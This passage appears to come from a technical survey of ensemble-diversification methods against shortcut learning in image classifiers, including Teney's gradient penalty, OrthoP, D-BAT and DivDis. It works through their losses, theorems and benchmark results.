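Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary training loss, $h^k$ is the input to the classifiers for training example $k$, and each gradient is taken of the classifier's highest class score. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Close to a training example $h^k$, a classifier's output is approximately

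$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^k) + (h - h^k) \cdot \nabla g_i(h^k).$$

The labels fix the same values for all classifiers at the training examples, but the penalty makes their slopes there differ. Their predictions should therefore agree on the training examples and diverge further away. The penalty avoids much of the conflict with the labels because two functions can have the same value at a point and different slopes.

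### The collages benchmark

To test the method, Teney and colleagues extended the dominoes to collages of four small pictures: an MNIST digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four is enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still predicts the label and the other three are randomised, so a network's score shows whether it uses the predictive picture.

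They trained small networks with two hidden layers on the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each group on each test set, where chance is 50%. The last row is for networks trained on collages with only one informative picture, so they had no easier feature to use.

| | MNIST digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
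| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One informative picture in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The first row is further direct evidence that new seeds alone do not change the feature. All 32 networks used the MNIST digit, and none did better than chance on the other pictures. Dropout and three other standard penalties barely changed this. With the gradient penalty, some networks learned each of the other pictures, but even 96 networks recovered only about 63% of the possible improvement over chance for vehicles.

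Teney and colleagues chose the best network separately for each test set, using that test set's labels. Luck in choosing cannot explain the results, because each test set has 10,240 collages and the best of 96 networks that guessed would score about 51%. But the scores show what is achievable when one already knows how to choose a network. Each network typically did well on one test set, and more of them used the easier pictures. Teney and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to produce candidates, from which one must be selected using extra information, and do not recommend it for building an ensemble.

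### The fixed feature extractor

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on natural photographs by applying it to small classifiers on top of a ResNet feature extractor with fixed weights. Training a large collection of classifiers takes little compute when they share an extractor, and the team ran all its experiments on one laptop. The improvements were smaller than on the collages.

One dataset shows people doing six activities, each in a typical place during training and a different place in testing. Climbers, for example, are on rock in training and on ice in testing. With 64 classifiers, the penalty raised the ensemble's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.1% and the best classifier's from 64.9% to 67.1%. An existing penalty on large outputs, which does not encourage classifiers to differ, reached 65.2% and 67.0%, so most of the gain may come from ordinary regularisation. On another dataset, which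 tests classifiers on an artistic style absent from training, the best classifier's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

Pagliardini and colleagues object that if simplicity bias has already made the extractor discard a feature, no classifier on top can recover it. Their logic is right. If the extractor gives a waterbird on land and a landbird on land the same features, every classifier that uses them must give both pictures the same answer, however strong the penalty.

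How much the objection matters depends on where the extractor came from. It does not affect the collages, where the classifiers received the pixels directly. For the activities, the extractor was a standard pretrained network, whose pretraining would not have led it to discard information about people just because the places were predictive in this dataset. The objection applies more strongly to the artistic styles, because Teney and colleagues fine-tuned the extractor on the training pictures in the ordinary way before fixing its weights.

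### Different gradients can carry the same information

The penalty has another weakness, even without an extractor. In the linear example, with training inputs $y(3, 1)$, a member's gradient is its weight vector. The weights $(1/3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both fit the labels and have a dot product of zero. One uses only the shortcut and the other only the core feature, as intended.

But $(0.4, -0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$ also fit the labels and have a dot product of zero, and training is more likely to find them because they are smaller. On the conflicting input $(3, -1)$, their outputs are 1.4 and 0.2, both with the wrong sign. A stronger penalty can push the dot product below zero and eventually make one member right. For example, $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.1, 0.7)$ give outputs of 2.0 and −0.4, and the second has the correct sign.

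Pagliardini and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested the method with only two classifiers on their dominoes of two digits. They used either the pixels or a small convolutional encoder, with five seeds each. When they kept ordinary accuracy close to 100%, accuracy with the easier digit randomised hardly improved. Other settings lowered ordinary accuracy, and still no pair captured both digits well. They suggest that a network's gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while encoding the same information. They also acknowledge that more classifiers might do better, which the collage results support. Needing dozens of candidates is still a drawback, because someone has to choose among them.

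### Training on what earlier networks did not use

One can remove the information an earlier network used from a new network's input, instead of discouraging the new network from using it. Morwani and colleagues do this with OrthoP, which builds on their finding that a network may use only a few dimensions of its input. They train one network, find the low-dimensional projection $P$ that it relies on, and train the next network on $P_\perp x$, the rest of the input. This can be repeated with more networks, and the ensemble combines them all.

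The second network's mistakes overlapped less with the first network's than an independently trained network's did. The resulting ensembles were also considerably more robust to Gaussian noise. Morwani and colleagues added this noise to the features from a fixed ResNet-50, not to the images.

Robustness to noise is only weak evidence about shortcuts. If several directions in the features encode the background, networks that use different directions are affected by different noise. Averaging them then improves robustness, even though they all still label the mallard by the trees. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would have distinguished this case from one in which some networks use the bird itself, but Morwani and colleagues did not report it.

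There is some reason to expect this problem. Teney and colleagues also began by training networks one after another, with the gradient penalty, and found that each new network used another pixel of the same MNIST digit, even after a very large number of networks. The networks used different pictures only when trained all at once. Yunis likewise needed several rounds of training before networks used the vehicles. OrthoP removes whole directions rather than single pixels, so it may need fewer rounds, but a shortcut present in many directions could remain after several rounds.

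### Opposite and independent predictions on other data

D-BAT trains ensemble members to make opposite predictions on separate, unlabelled inputs, while DivDis trains them to make independent ones. The difference matters most for a function and its exact negation, which always disagree but are not independent. Lee and colleagues use this example to argue for independence.

Suppose one member labels birds by their background. Two candidates for the other member are the negation of this rule and a rule that uses the bird. On an evenly mixed unlabelled set, they answer as follows:

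| Unlabelled picture | Background rule | Its negation | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | landbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | landbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | waterbird | landbird | landbird |

The negation of the background rule differs from it on all four pictures, while the bird rule differs from it on only two. The negation is therefore the better second member if judged by the amount of disagreement, even though it uses only the background.

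Ranking them by independence reverses the order. Independence can be measured by the mutual information between the two members' answers across the whole set. This is different from the mutual information that measures an ensemble's disagreement on a single input. The background rule's answer determines the negation's answer, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. It gives no information about the bird rule's answer, so that mutual information is 0.

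If the unlabelled set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the bird rule and the negation of the background rule give identical answers. A method that seeks independence would then penalise the correct second member, because it contradicts the background rule every time.

Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection with points on a plane, where one member separates the classes with a horizontal line. The most different rule that fits the labels is a vertical line, but minimising mutual information selects a diagonal one, which mixes the two features. They present this as a flaw in the measure and describe their setup as similar to an experiment by Lee and colleagues. But they took unlabelled points only from the regions where the horizontal and vertical rules conflict, whereas Lee and colleagues describe unlabelled points from all four regions. When the points are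 spread evenly over all four, the two rules are independent and their mutual information is zero. Which measure is better therefore depends on the mix of unlabelled data.

A member that answers "waterbird" for every unlabelled picture is also trivially independent of any other member, so Lee and colleagues add a term that discourages such one-sided answers.

### Why separate unlabelled inputs help

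Both evasions are harder because every member must also fit the training labels. To use the negation, a network has to follow the background on the training pictures and give the opposite answer on the unlabelled ones, so it must be able to tell the two sets apart, perhaps by their sharpness or colour. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the sets apart is easier than learning another feature. If some unlabelled pictures look just like training pictures, a network cannot reverse its answers on them without also getting training pictures wrong.

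Suppose instead that the unlabelled pictures have the same backgrounds as the training pictures, and that both members use only the background. The training labels then determine each member's prediction for each background, so the members must agree on every unlabelled picture. If they disagree on any, at least one member is using something other than the background. Disagreement on training-like pictures doesn't show this, because a member may just have misfitted some labels.

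Encouraging members to disagree on unlabelled pictures instead also removes the conflict that worsens performance in large networks. When two members disagree about a picture, at least one is still wrong, but the training loss doesn't include a label for that picture. Both members can therefore fit every training label perfectly and still give different answers for the mallard.

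## D-BAT: training a second network to contradict the first

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, first trains one network normally. It then trains a second network to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs, called the disagreement data.

### Bounding an unknown error by a disagreement

Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from a worst-case argument about new, unlabeled inputs. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(h, h')$ be the average loss of $h$ on the new inputs when the predictions of $h'$ are used as labels. If the loss counts mistakes, this is the share of new inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. Let $\mathcal{H}^\star$ be the set of predictors with the lowest achievable loss on the training data, a strict version of the set $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ used to define underspecification.

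The argument assumes that at least one predictor in $\mathcal{H}^\star$ is also right on the new inputs. For the bird pictures, this would be a rule that uses the bird. The error of the first network $h_1$ is its disagreement with that correct predictor, so it cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any member of the set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(h_1, h_{\text{true}}) \;\le\; \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}^\star} \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(h_1, h_2).$$

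The right-hand side involves no labels for the new inputs. One could estimate it by searching for a predictor that fits the training labels and contradicts $h_1$ as much as possible. This predictor is D-BAT's second network. Older theory on adapting models to new data uses a similar quantity, called discrepancy, but takes the maximum over all predictors. Restricting the maximum to predictors that fit the training data gives a tighter bound.

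Suppose only two rules fit the training pictures, one using the background and one using the bird. On an evenly mixed set they disagree half the time, so the bound is 50%, which equals the background rule's error. But the bound is also 50% if $h_1$ is the bird rule, whose error is zero. The bound therefore can't be used to tell which rule is right.

Large networks can also represent far more than two rules. One of them gives the correct label on every training picture and contradicts $h_1$ on everything else. The maximum is therefore 100%, so the bound gives no information about $h_1$. The derivation gives a good reason to look for a contradicting network, but it does not guarantee that this network will use the bird.

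### From the bound to a loss

To make the search practical, Pagliardini and colleagues minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement. They also replace the strict requirement to fit the training data with the ordinary training loss, and add the agreement as a penalty:

$$\min_{h_2} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathcal{A}(h_1, h_2).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the initialisation scale of the linear example. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on one unlabelled input is

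$$\mathcal{A}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\bigl(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\bigr),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. If each network's answer were a random draw from its own probabilities, the sum in brackets would be the chance that the answers differ.

| First network's probability for "landbird" | Second network's probability | Chance that the answers differ | Penalty (nats) |
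|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 3.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.961 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | any | 0.500 | 0.69 |

The penalty for confident agreement is about 80 times as large as the penalty for confident disagreement. When the first network gives both classes equal probability, the penalty is the same whatever the second network predicts, so that picture's penalty has no effect on training. When the first network gives "landbird" a probability of 1, the penalty equals the cross-entropy loss for a picture labelled "waterbird". D-BAT is therefore close to labelling the disagreement data with the first network and training the second on the opposite labels.

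### Training one network after another

The first network stays fixed while the second trains. Each training step draws some labelled examples and some disagreement inputs, adds the two losses and updates the second network.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but found this unstable. Joint training tended to produce two fairly complex predictors and lose the simplest one. They wanted to keep the simplest predictor because nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, and the simple feature may be the right one.

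In larger ensembles, each new network's penalty is averaged over all earlier members. With only two classes, a third network cannot contradict both of two members that already disagree. If they give "landbird" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the third network's penalty is smallest when it outputs 0.5. The penalty favors a definite prediction only where the first two still agree.

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class $\hat y$ that one of the networks predicts and treats all the others as a single class, "not $\hat y$". The penalty becomes

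$$-\log\bigl(p_1(\hat y)\,(1-p_2(\hat y)) + (1-p_1(\hat y))\,p_2(\hat y)\bigr).$$

Either network can supply $\hat y$, and both versions worked well. Suppose the first network is shown a 7 in the colour of the 3s and gives "3" a probability of 0.98. If the second gives "3" only 0.01, the penalty is 0.03, whether it ranks "7" or "4" highest. The penalty only pushes the second network away from the first network's answer, so it has to learn from the labelled data which alternative is correct.

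D-BAT's penalty uses a logarithm instead of counting disagreements, because a count has no useful gradient. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimising two such substitutes from related work can fail to achieve the best trade-off between fitting the labels and disagreeing when there are more than two classes. They also point out that D-BAT's substitute has no formal guarantee of achieving it. Their replacement, $-\log(1 - p_2(\hat y))$, where $\hat y$ is the class predicted by the first network, has this guarantee. It is identical to D-BAT's penalty when the first network is certain, so the theoretical gap is small for confident networks. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and unrestricted predictors, and it covers only how much the networks disagree, not which feature the second one uses.

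### How strongly to disagree

The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, depending on the experiment. A simple calculation shows what it does. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up a share $a$ of the training data and a share $b$ of the disagreement data, and the first network is certain of the correct label. If the second network can set its prediction for each kind of picture separately, the loss is lowest when it gives the correct label a probability of

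$$\frac{a}{a + \alpha b}.$$

For a kind that is equally common in both datasets, this is 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$. For a kind that never occurs in training, $a$ is zero, and the best answer is to contradict the first network completely, however small $\alpha$ is. A small $\alpha$ therefore preserves the answers that the labels determine, and the penalty determines the rest.

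Real networks cannot set each prediction separately, so the choice of penalty weight also depends on the network and the data. Pagliardini and colleagues needed smaller weights for large networks, which can more easily find ways to disagree without learning a new feature. They also preferred smaller weights when the disagreement data resembled the training data, because the first network may already be right on such inputs and a strong penalty would then make the second one wrong.

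### A theorem for two equally predictive features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case. Each input has two binary features, say colour and shape. In the training data, both always equal the label, and the two labels are equally common. The first network has learned to predict the colour. The disagreement data contain the two combinations in which colour and shape differ, also in equal numbers. The second network will then predict the shape and ignore the colour.

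The proof goes through the four combinations:

| Colour | Shape | Where it occurs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Training, label 0 | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| 1 | 1 | Training, label 1 | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
| 1 | 0 | Disagreement data | 1 | 0, to contradict |
| 0 | 1 | Disagreement data | 0 | 1, to contradict |

On the last two rows, the average penalty is

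$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[-\log p_2(0 \mid \text{colour } 1, \text{shape } 0) - \log p_2(1 \mid \text{colour } 0, \text{shape } 1)\bigr].$$

Its minimum is zero, reached when both probabilities are 1. The second network's answers then match the shape in every row.

This proof works only if the disagreement data contain no combination of colour and shape that occurs in training. The theorem's wording is slightly looser, describing the disagreement data as uniform over all triples of colour, shape and label outside the training distribution. Taken literally, this includes triples whose colour and shape match each other but have the wrong label. Since the labels are hidden, a third of the disagreement inputs would then look exactly like training inputs. The proof leaves these out and averages only over the two mismatched combinations.

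If matching combinations appear, the second network cannot both fit their labels and contradict the first network on them. Suppose all four combinations are equally common in the disagreement data. By the formula for $\alpha$, the second network then gives the correct label on a matching input a probability of $2/(2+\alpha)$. This is 0.67 at $\alpha = 1$ and drops below one half when $\alpha$ exceeds 2. The second network then contradicts the colour on all four combinations, so it is the negation of the first. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove the same result for points on a plane when the disagreement data are evenly mixed and the predictions are all-or-nothing.

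The theorem also depends on there being just two features, colour and shape. In the previous section's evasion, a network follows the shortcut on the training data and reverses it on the disagreement data. Here, a network can tell which dataset an input belongs to only by comparing its colour with its shape. If it reversed the colour rule on exactly the mismatched inputs, it would give the same answers as the shape rule, so the evasion and the intended solution are the same. Photographs usually contain other clues about which dataset they come from, which a network could use for the evasion.

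### Results when the shortcut is perfect in training

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six datasets. In Coloured MNIST and the two dominoes datasets, the shortcut predicts every training label. For the disagreement data, they compared unlabelled inputs from the test distribution with inputs from another distribution.

For the dominoes, the other inputs pair a 0 or 1 with clothing other than coats and dresses, or with CIFAR-10 pictures of things other than cars and trucks, such as frogs and cats. For Coloured MNIST, the researchers removed the digits 5 to 9 from the task and used them, in random colours, as disagreement data. This left five classes, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with those of the ten-class version.

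The table gives test accuracy in percent for a single network, averaged over several seeds. For D-BAT, that network is the better of the two members.

| Dataset | Plain | D-BAT, test-distribution inputs | Plain | D-BAT, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit-and-clothing dominoes | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit-and-vehicle dominoes | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
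| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

On the first three datasets, plain training does little better than chance (10% for ten classes, 20% for five and 50% for two). D-BAT finds a network that uses the harder feature, and uses it well for digits and clothing. It needed only two networks, while the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues works best with dozens of candidates.

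The results with test-distribution inputs are better than expected from the theorem. In the dominoes test distribution the digit is random, so about half of the disagreement pictures contain a combination that also occurs in training, a case the theorem does not cover. D-BAT may still have worked because $\alpha$ was never above 1, which in the four-combination example is low enough for the training labels to outweigh the disagreement term on matching inputs.

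Pictures of shirts and shoes can teach a network to distinguish coats from dresses. Each item appears with both digits, so a network that ignores the digit cannot contradict the first network every time. But it can answer 0.5 on these pictures, for a penalty of about 0.69 nats each, compared with about 3.24 for a network that follows the digit. The penalty therefore discourages using the digit even when the second half of the domino is irrelevant to the task.

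A network could also reach an even lower loss, only 0.04, by following the digit on coats and dresses and reversing it on all other clothing. It would then score at chance on the test, where the clothing is always a coat or a dress. The 89.0% accuracy shows that this mostly did not happen with clothing. For vehicles, the 58.0% accuracy could mean that it partly happened, or that vehicles are hard to learn.

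Several earlier remedies for shortcuts cannot work under complete correlation. Some train a second network with more weight on the examples that a first, biased network gets wrong, but here the first network gets none wrong. Another searches a trained network for a smaller one that does not use the shortcut. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried this on dominoes made of two digits, the smaller networks did no better than chance once the easier digit was random. The researchers suggest that the original network had ignored the harder digit completely, so no smaller network within it could use that digit.

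### How the better member was chosen

The single-network figures depend on knowing which member is better. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better member by its accuracy on labelled validation data. According to their appendices, the shortcut is random in the validation data for Coloured MNIST and the dominoes, as it is in the test data. Waterbirds has an evenly mixed validation set, and the Office-Home validation pictures come from the test domain. Camelyon17 is the only dataset whose validation and test images come from different sources, in this case different hospitals.

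On five of the six datasets, then, the choice used labelled examples on which the shortcut fails or which match the test conditions. The researchers also used validation accuracy to set $\alpha$ on the three natural datasets. On Waterbirds, they reused the validation pictures, without their labels, as the disagreement data.

The gains are still real, because choosing between two plainly trained networks would not help if both used the digit. A handful of labelled examples is also enough to tell the members apart when one has accuracy near 50% and the other near 95%, and DivDis explicitly includes this step. But someone with only the original training data would have no reason to prefer the second member, since both fit those data.

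Averaging the two members' predictions would not resolve their disagreement either. If one gives "landbird" a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, the average is 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues report no ensemble accuracy for the three datasets with a perfect shortcut. On Camelyon17, the D-BAT ensemble scored 91.9% with test-distribution inputs and 85.9% with other inputs, below the better member's 93.1% and 88.8%. The Waterbirds ensemble scored 87.5%, also slightly below its better member.

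### Results on natural images

Waterbirds is easier than the dominoes in one respect, because 5% of its training pictures already contradict the shortcut. D-BAT raised overall accuracy on the evenly split test set by 2.7 percentage points. This figure is not worst-group accuracy. Minority groups make up half the test set, so if accuracy on the other half stayed the same, average accuracy on the minority groups rose by only about 5 points.

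Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. The networks trained on product photos and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs. The disagreement data were either unlabelled ordinary photographs or artworks. The dataset has no known shortcut, and D-BAT made almost no difference to single networks. D-BAT ensembles of two improved on ordinary ensembles by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and larger ensembles also showed an advantage.

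D-BAT's most impressive result on natural data was on Camelyon17, where it raised accuracy at the test hospital from 80.3% to 93.1%. When the disagreement data came from a different hospital, accuracy was still 88.8%. D-BAT also beat many previously published results on this dataset.

It is less clear that disagreement caused this gain. With two classes, a network that always contradicted a plain network, which is right on about 80% of the test patches, would be right on about 20%. For one network to score 93.1% and the other 80.3%, they must agree on at least 73% of the patches. The best $\alpha$ was $10^{-6}$, the smallest value tried, so the penalty's gradient on the network's output is at most one millionth per patch. By comparison, the classification loss has a gradient of 0.02 on a training patch that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.98.

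Another difference may matter more. Only the second network processes unlabelled patches from a new hospital during training. ResNet-50, the type of network used here, normally rescales its internal signals using averages over its training images. The new patches could shift those averages towards that hospital's stains regardless of the penalty, and adapting the averages is itself an established technique. Training with $\alpha = 0$ on the same patches would test this explanation, but the six values tried did not include zero.

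D-BAT showed little benefit in a later test at much larger scale. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained D-BAT ensembles of five networks on ImageNet. The disagreement data were unlabelled pictures from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet categories in other styles, such as comics. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 45.2%, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary network. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five members gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, fewer than the 1.09 from an ordinary ensemble.

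This is weak evidence against D-BAT as originally proposed. To save computation, Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers on top of a fixed network, and they trained all members at once. Pagliardini and colleagues had argued against both choices. The result does suggest that D-BAT may lose its benefits when training large networks separately takes too much computation.

### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

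Disagreement should also make an ensemble less confident when it does not know the answer. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this in two experiments.

In the first, ensembles of two small networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The disagreement data were the digits 2 to 9, some of them randomly cropped. The researchers then measured the entropy of the average prediction on artificial images of the form

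$$t \times \text{one} + (1-t) \times \text{zero}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2.$$

The images are real digits at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. Values of $t$ in between blend the two digits, and values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them. An ideal ensemble would be certain only about the real digits.

Ordinary ensembles were uncertain near the decision boundary, where a blend could be either digit, but confident about the exaggerated images. D-BAT ensembles were uncertain about both. Accuracy on real digits was similar, at 99%, but the D-BAT ensembles' uncertainty varied considerably across the 20 seeds. The researchers explain that training never targeted the exaggerated images and that two networks can differ in many ways. A single D-BAT ensemble may therefore still be confident about some of these images.

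The second experiment used ensembles of four networks, trained on five CIFAR-10 classes with the other five as disagreement data. The unfamiliar inputs came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. On these inputs, ordinary ensembles and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles usually gave it less than 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT, 92% for ordinary ensembles and 90.4% for dropout.

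D-BAT had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that trained on pictures of other classes. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary ensemble to assign equal probability to every class on the same extra pictures.

D-BAT's apparent advantage also depends on how uncertainty is scored. Rubinstein and colleagues tested how well their ensembles could tell ImageNet photographs from photographs of other categories, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on the members' separate predictions gave 0.939 for D-BAT and 0.589 for an ordinary ensemble. But when they used the confidence of the ensemble's average prediction instead, the ordinary ensemble reached 0.911, which removed most of the difference.

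These tests all use unfamiliar inputs, so they don't measure whether the members disagree on minority examples like the mallard, where familiar features conflict. The dominoes accuracies allow a rough estimate of that disagreement. On digits and vehicles, a plain network scores 50.0%, as it would if it always followed the digit and got every conflicting picture wrong. If the first member does this, the two members disagree on a conflicting picture exactly when the second is right.

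With inputs from the test distribution, the second member is right on 73.3% of all pictures. Its accuracy on conflicting pictures is about 47% if it makes no mistakes on matching ones, and 73% if it is equally accurate on both kinds. In the second case, it also contradicts a correct first member on 27% of matching pictures. With other inputs, the same two assumptions give 16% and 58% accuracy on conflicting pictures. For digits and clothing, the same reasoning suggests that the members disagree on at least 84% of conflicting pictures with test-distribution inputs. When they disagree as confidently as in the 0.98 and 0.02 example, their mutual information is 0.86 bits, far above the 0.3-bit threshold used earlier for deferral.

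### Telling the two datasets apart

The main limitation Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge is that the second network may learn to recognise the disagreement data and reverse its answers only there. Both parts of the loss would then be low and the pair would appear very diverse, but the two members would still make the same mistakes on new pictures that resemble the training set.

On Camelyon17, for example, a network could use each hospital's stain to identify which dataset an image comes from. This is one reason a large $\alpha$ is risky for large networks, which can easily learn this distinction. Good disagreement data would differ from the training data mainly in how the relevant features combine, not in sharpness, colour or style. But choosing such data requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

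Creating disagreement data artificially does not avoid this problem. For points on a plane, Pagliardini and colleagues found suitable inputs by moving each training point slightly in the direction that most reduced the networks' agreement. The same approach failed for deep networks on images, because tiny changes that leave a picture looking the same can be enough to make two networks disagree.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses blurred copies of the training images instead. Its preliminary test measured how uncertain an ordinary ensemble of five became when satellite pictures were distorted. The ensemble stayed fairly confident when the pictures were rotated by 90 degrees or had patches cut out, so the paper chose blur. Blur may help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is poorly suited to breaking a shortcut, because a blurred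 waterbird on water still has a matching bird and background, and the blur itself reveals which dataset the picture belongs to.

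## DivDis: independent heads and a few labels to choose between them

D-BAT trains whole networks one after another, and the user then has to work out which one to trust. DivDis trains all its members at once, as output heads on a single shared network, and has a second stage that uses a few additional labels to choose between them.

### One network, several heads

The shared network turns a picture into features, and each head is a last layer that turns those features into class probabilities. Lee and colleagues use two heads in most experiments. They train the heads and the shared network together to minimise

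$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} D_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled data. The second penalises $D_{ij}$, the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on unlabelled data. This data should come from the conditions where the model will be used. The third term, $R_i$, keeps each head's overall label frequencies plausible. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

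To compute the second term for a batch of $B$ unlabelled pictures, let $p_i(a \mid x)$ be the probability that head $i$ gives class $a$ for picture $x$. Then

$$P_{ij}(a,b) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} p_i(a \mid x)\,p_j(b \mid x), \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)},$$

where $P_i(a)$ is the average probability that head $i$ gives class $a$ over the batch. D-BAT's penalty has a value for every single picture, whereas this one measures a pattern across many pictures. For a batch of one it is zero whatever the heads predict. A training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

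### Agreement, independence and indecision

Suppose the first head follows the background, and the unlabelled set contains the four kinds of bird picture in equal numbers. The table gives probabilities for "landbird" from the first head and from three possible second heads.

| Unlabelled picture | First head | Second head: same rule | Second head: bird rule | Second head: undecided on conflicts |
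|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on land | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information with the first head (bits) | – | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

When both heads follow the background, only two pairs of answers occur, each half the time. If the answers were independent, each of these pairs would occur a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is

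$$2 \times 0.5 \times \log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

When the second head follows the bird, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs a quarter of the time. This equals the product of the two predictions' separate frequencies, so every logarithm is zero.

A head that reversed the background rule would also score 1 bit, which is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence instead of rewarding opposition. The intended pair of heads has no penalty here, so even a large weight on the penalty does not push either head away from the right answer. D-BAT penalises the same pair on the two kinds of picture where bird and background match. This difference may be why $\lambda_1$ could be 10 in most experiments and 1,000 in a language task, while D-BAT's $\alpha$ never exceeded 1. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves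 that the intended pair has zero penalty only if the two features are independent in the unlabelled data.

A second head that learns nothing about birds and answers 0.5 whenever bird and background conflict still removes 81% of the penalty, as the last column of the table shows. Daniels and colleagues criticise DivDis for having no term that rewards confident answers, and report that its accuracy on the two features combined was relatively poor on realistic datasets.

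The third term of the loss discourages one-sided predictions. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a head's label frequencies on the unlabelled data and the frequencies the user expects. The user can set these expected frequencies using the labelled data as a guide. If the expected split is even, a head that always predicts "landbird" has a divergence of 1 bit. The term raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC but made almost no difference in two tests on CelebA-CC. The expected frequencies need not be exact. On ordinary Waterbirds, a badly wrong setting of 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

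### Choosing a head

After training, both heads fit the labelled data, so choosing between them requires more information. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

*Active querying* ranks the unlabelled pictures by how far apart the heads' predictions are, summed over all pairs of heads. Someone labels the top few, 16 by default, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. With two classes and two heads that predict different classes for a picture, its label shows which head is right. If the better head is right on 80% of the pictures where the two disagree, choosing by one label gives the wrong head 20% of the time, but choosing by 16 independent labels does so less than 1% of the time.

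*Random querying* labels pictures drawn at random from the same set. The labeling can happen before training because the choice of pictures does not depend on the heads. But many labels are wasted on pictures where the heads agree. In the four-picture example, the heads disagree on half the pictures, so four random labels fail to distinguish the heads about 6% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for random labels. If the best of $N$ heads has an error rate lower than the next best by $\Delta$, then

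$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to find it with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For two heads with accuracies of 90% and 60% and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 98 labels, and for twenty heads with the same gap it gives 149. The bound is very cautious. On the dominoes that join a digit to a car or truck, 32 random labels were enough in practice, and active querying needed only one.

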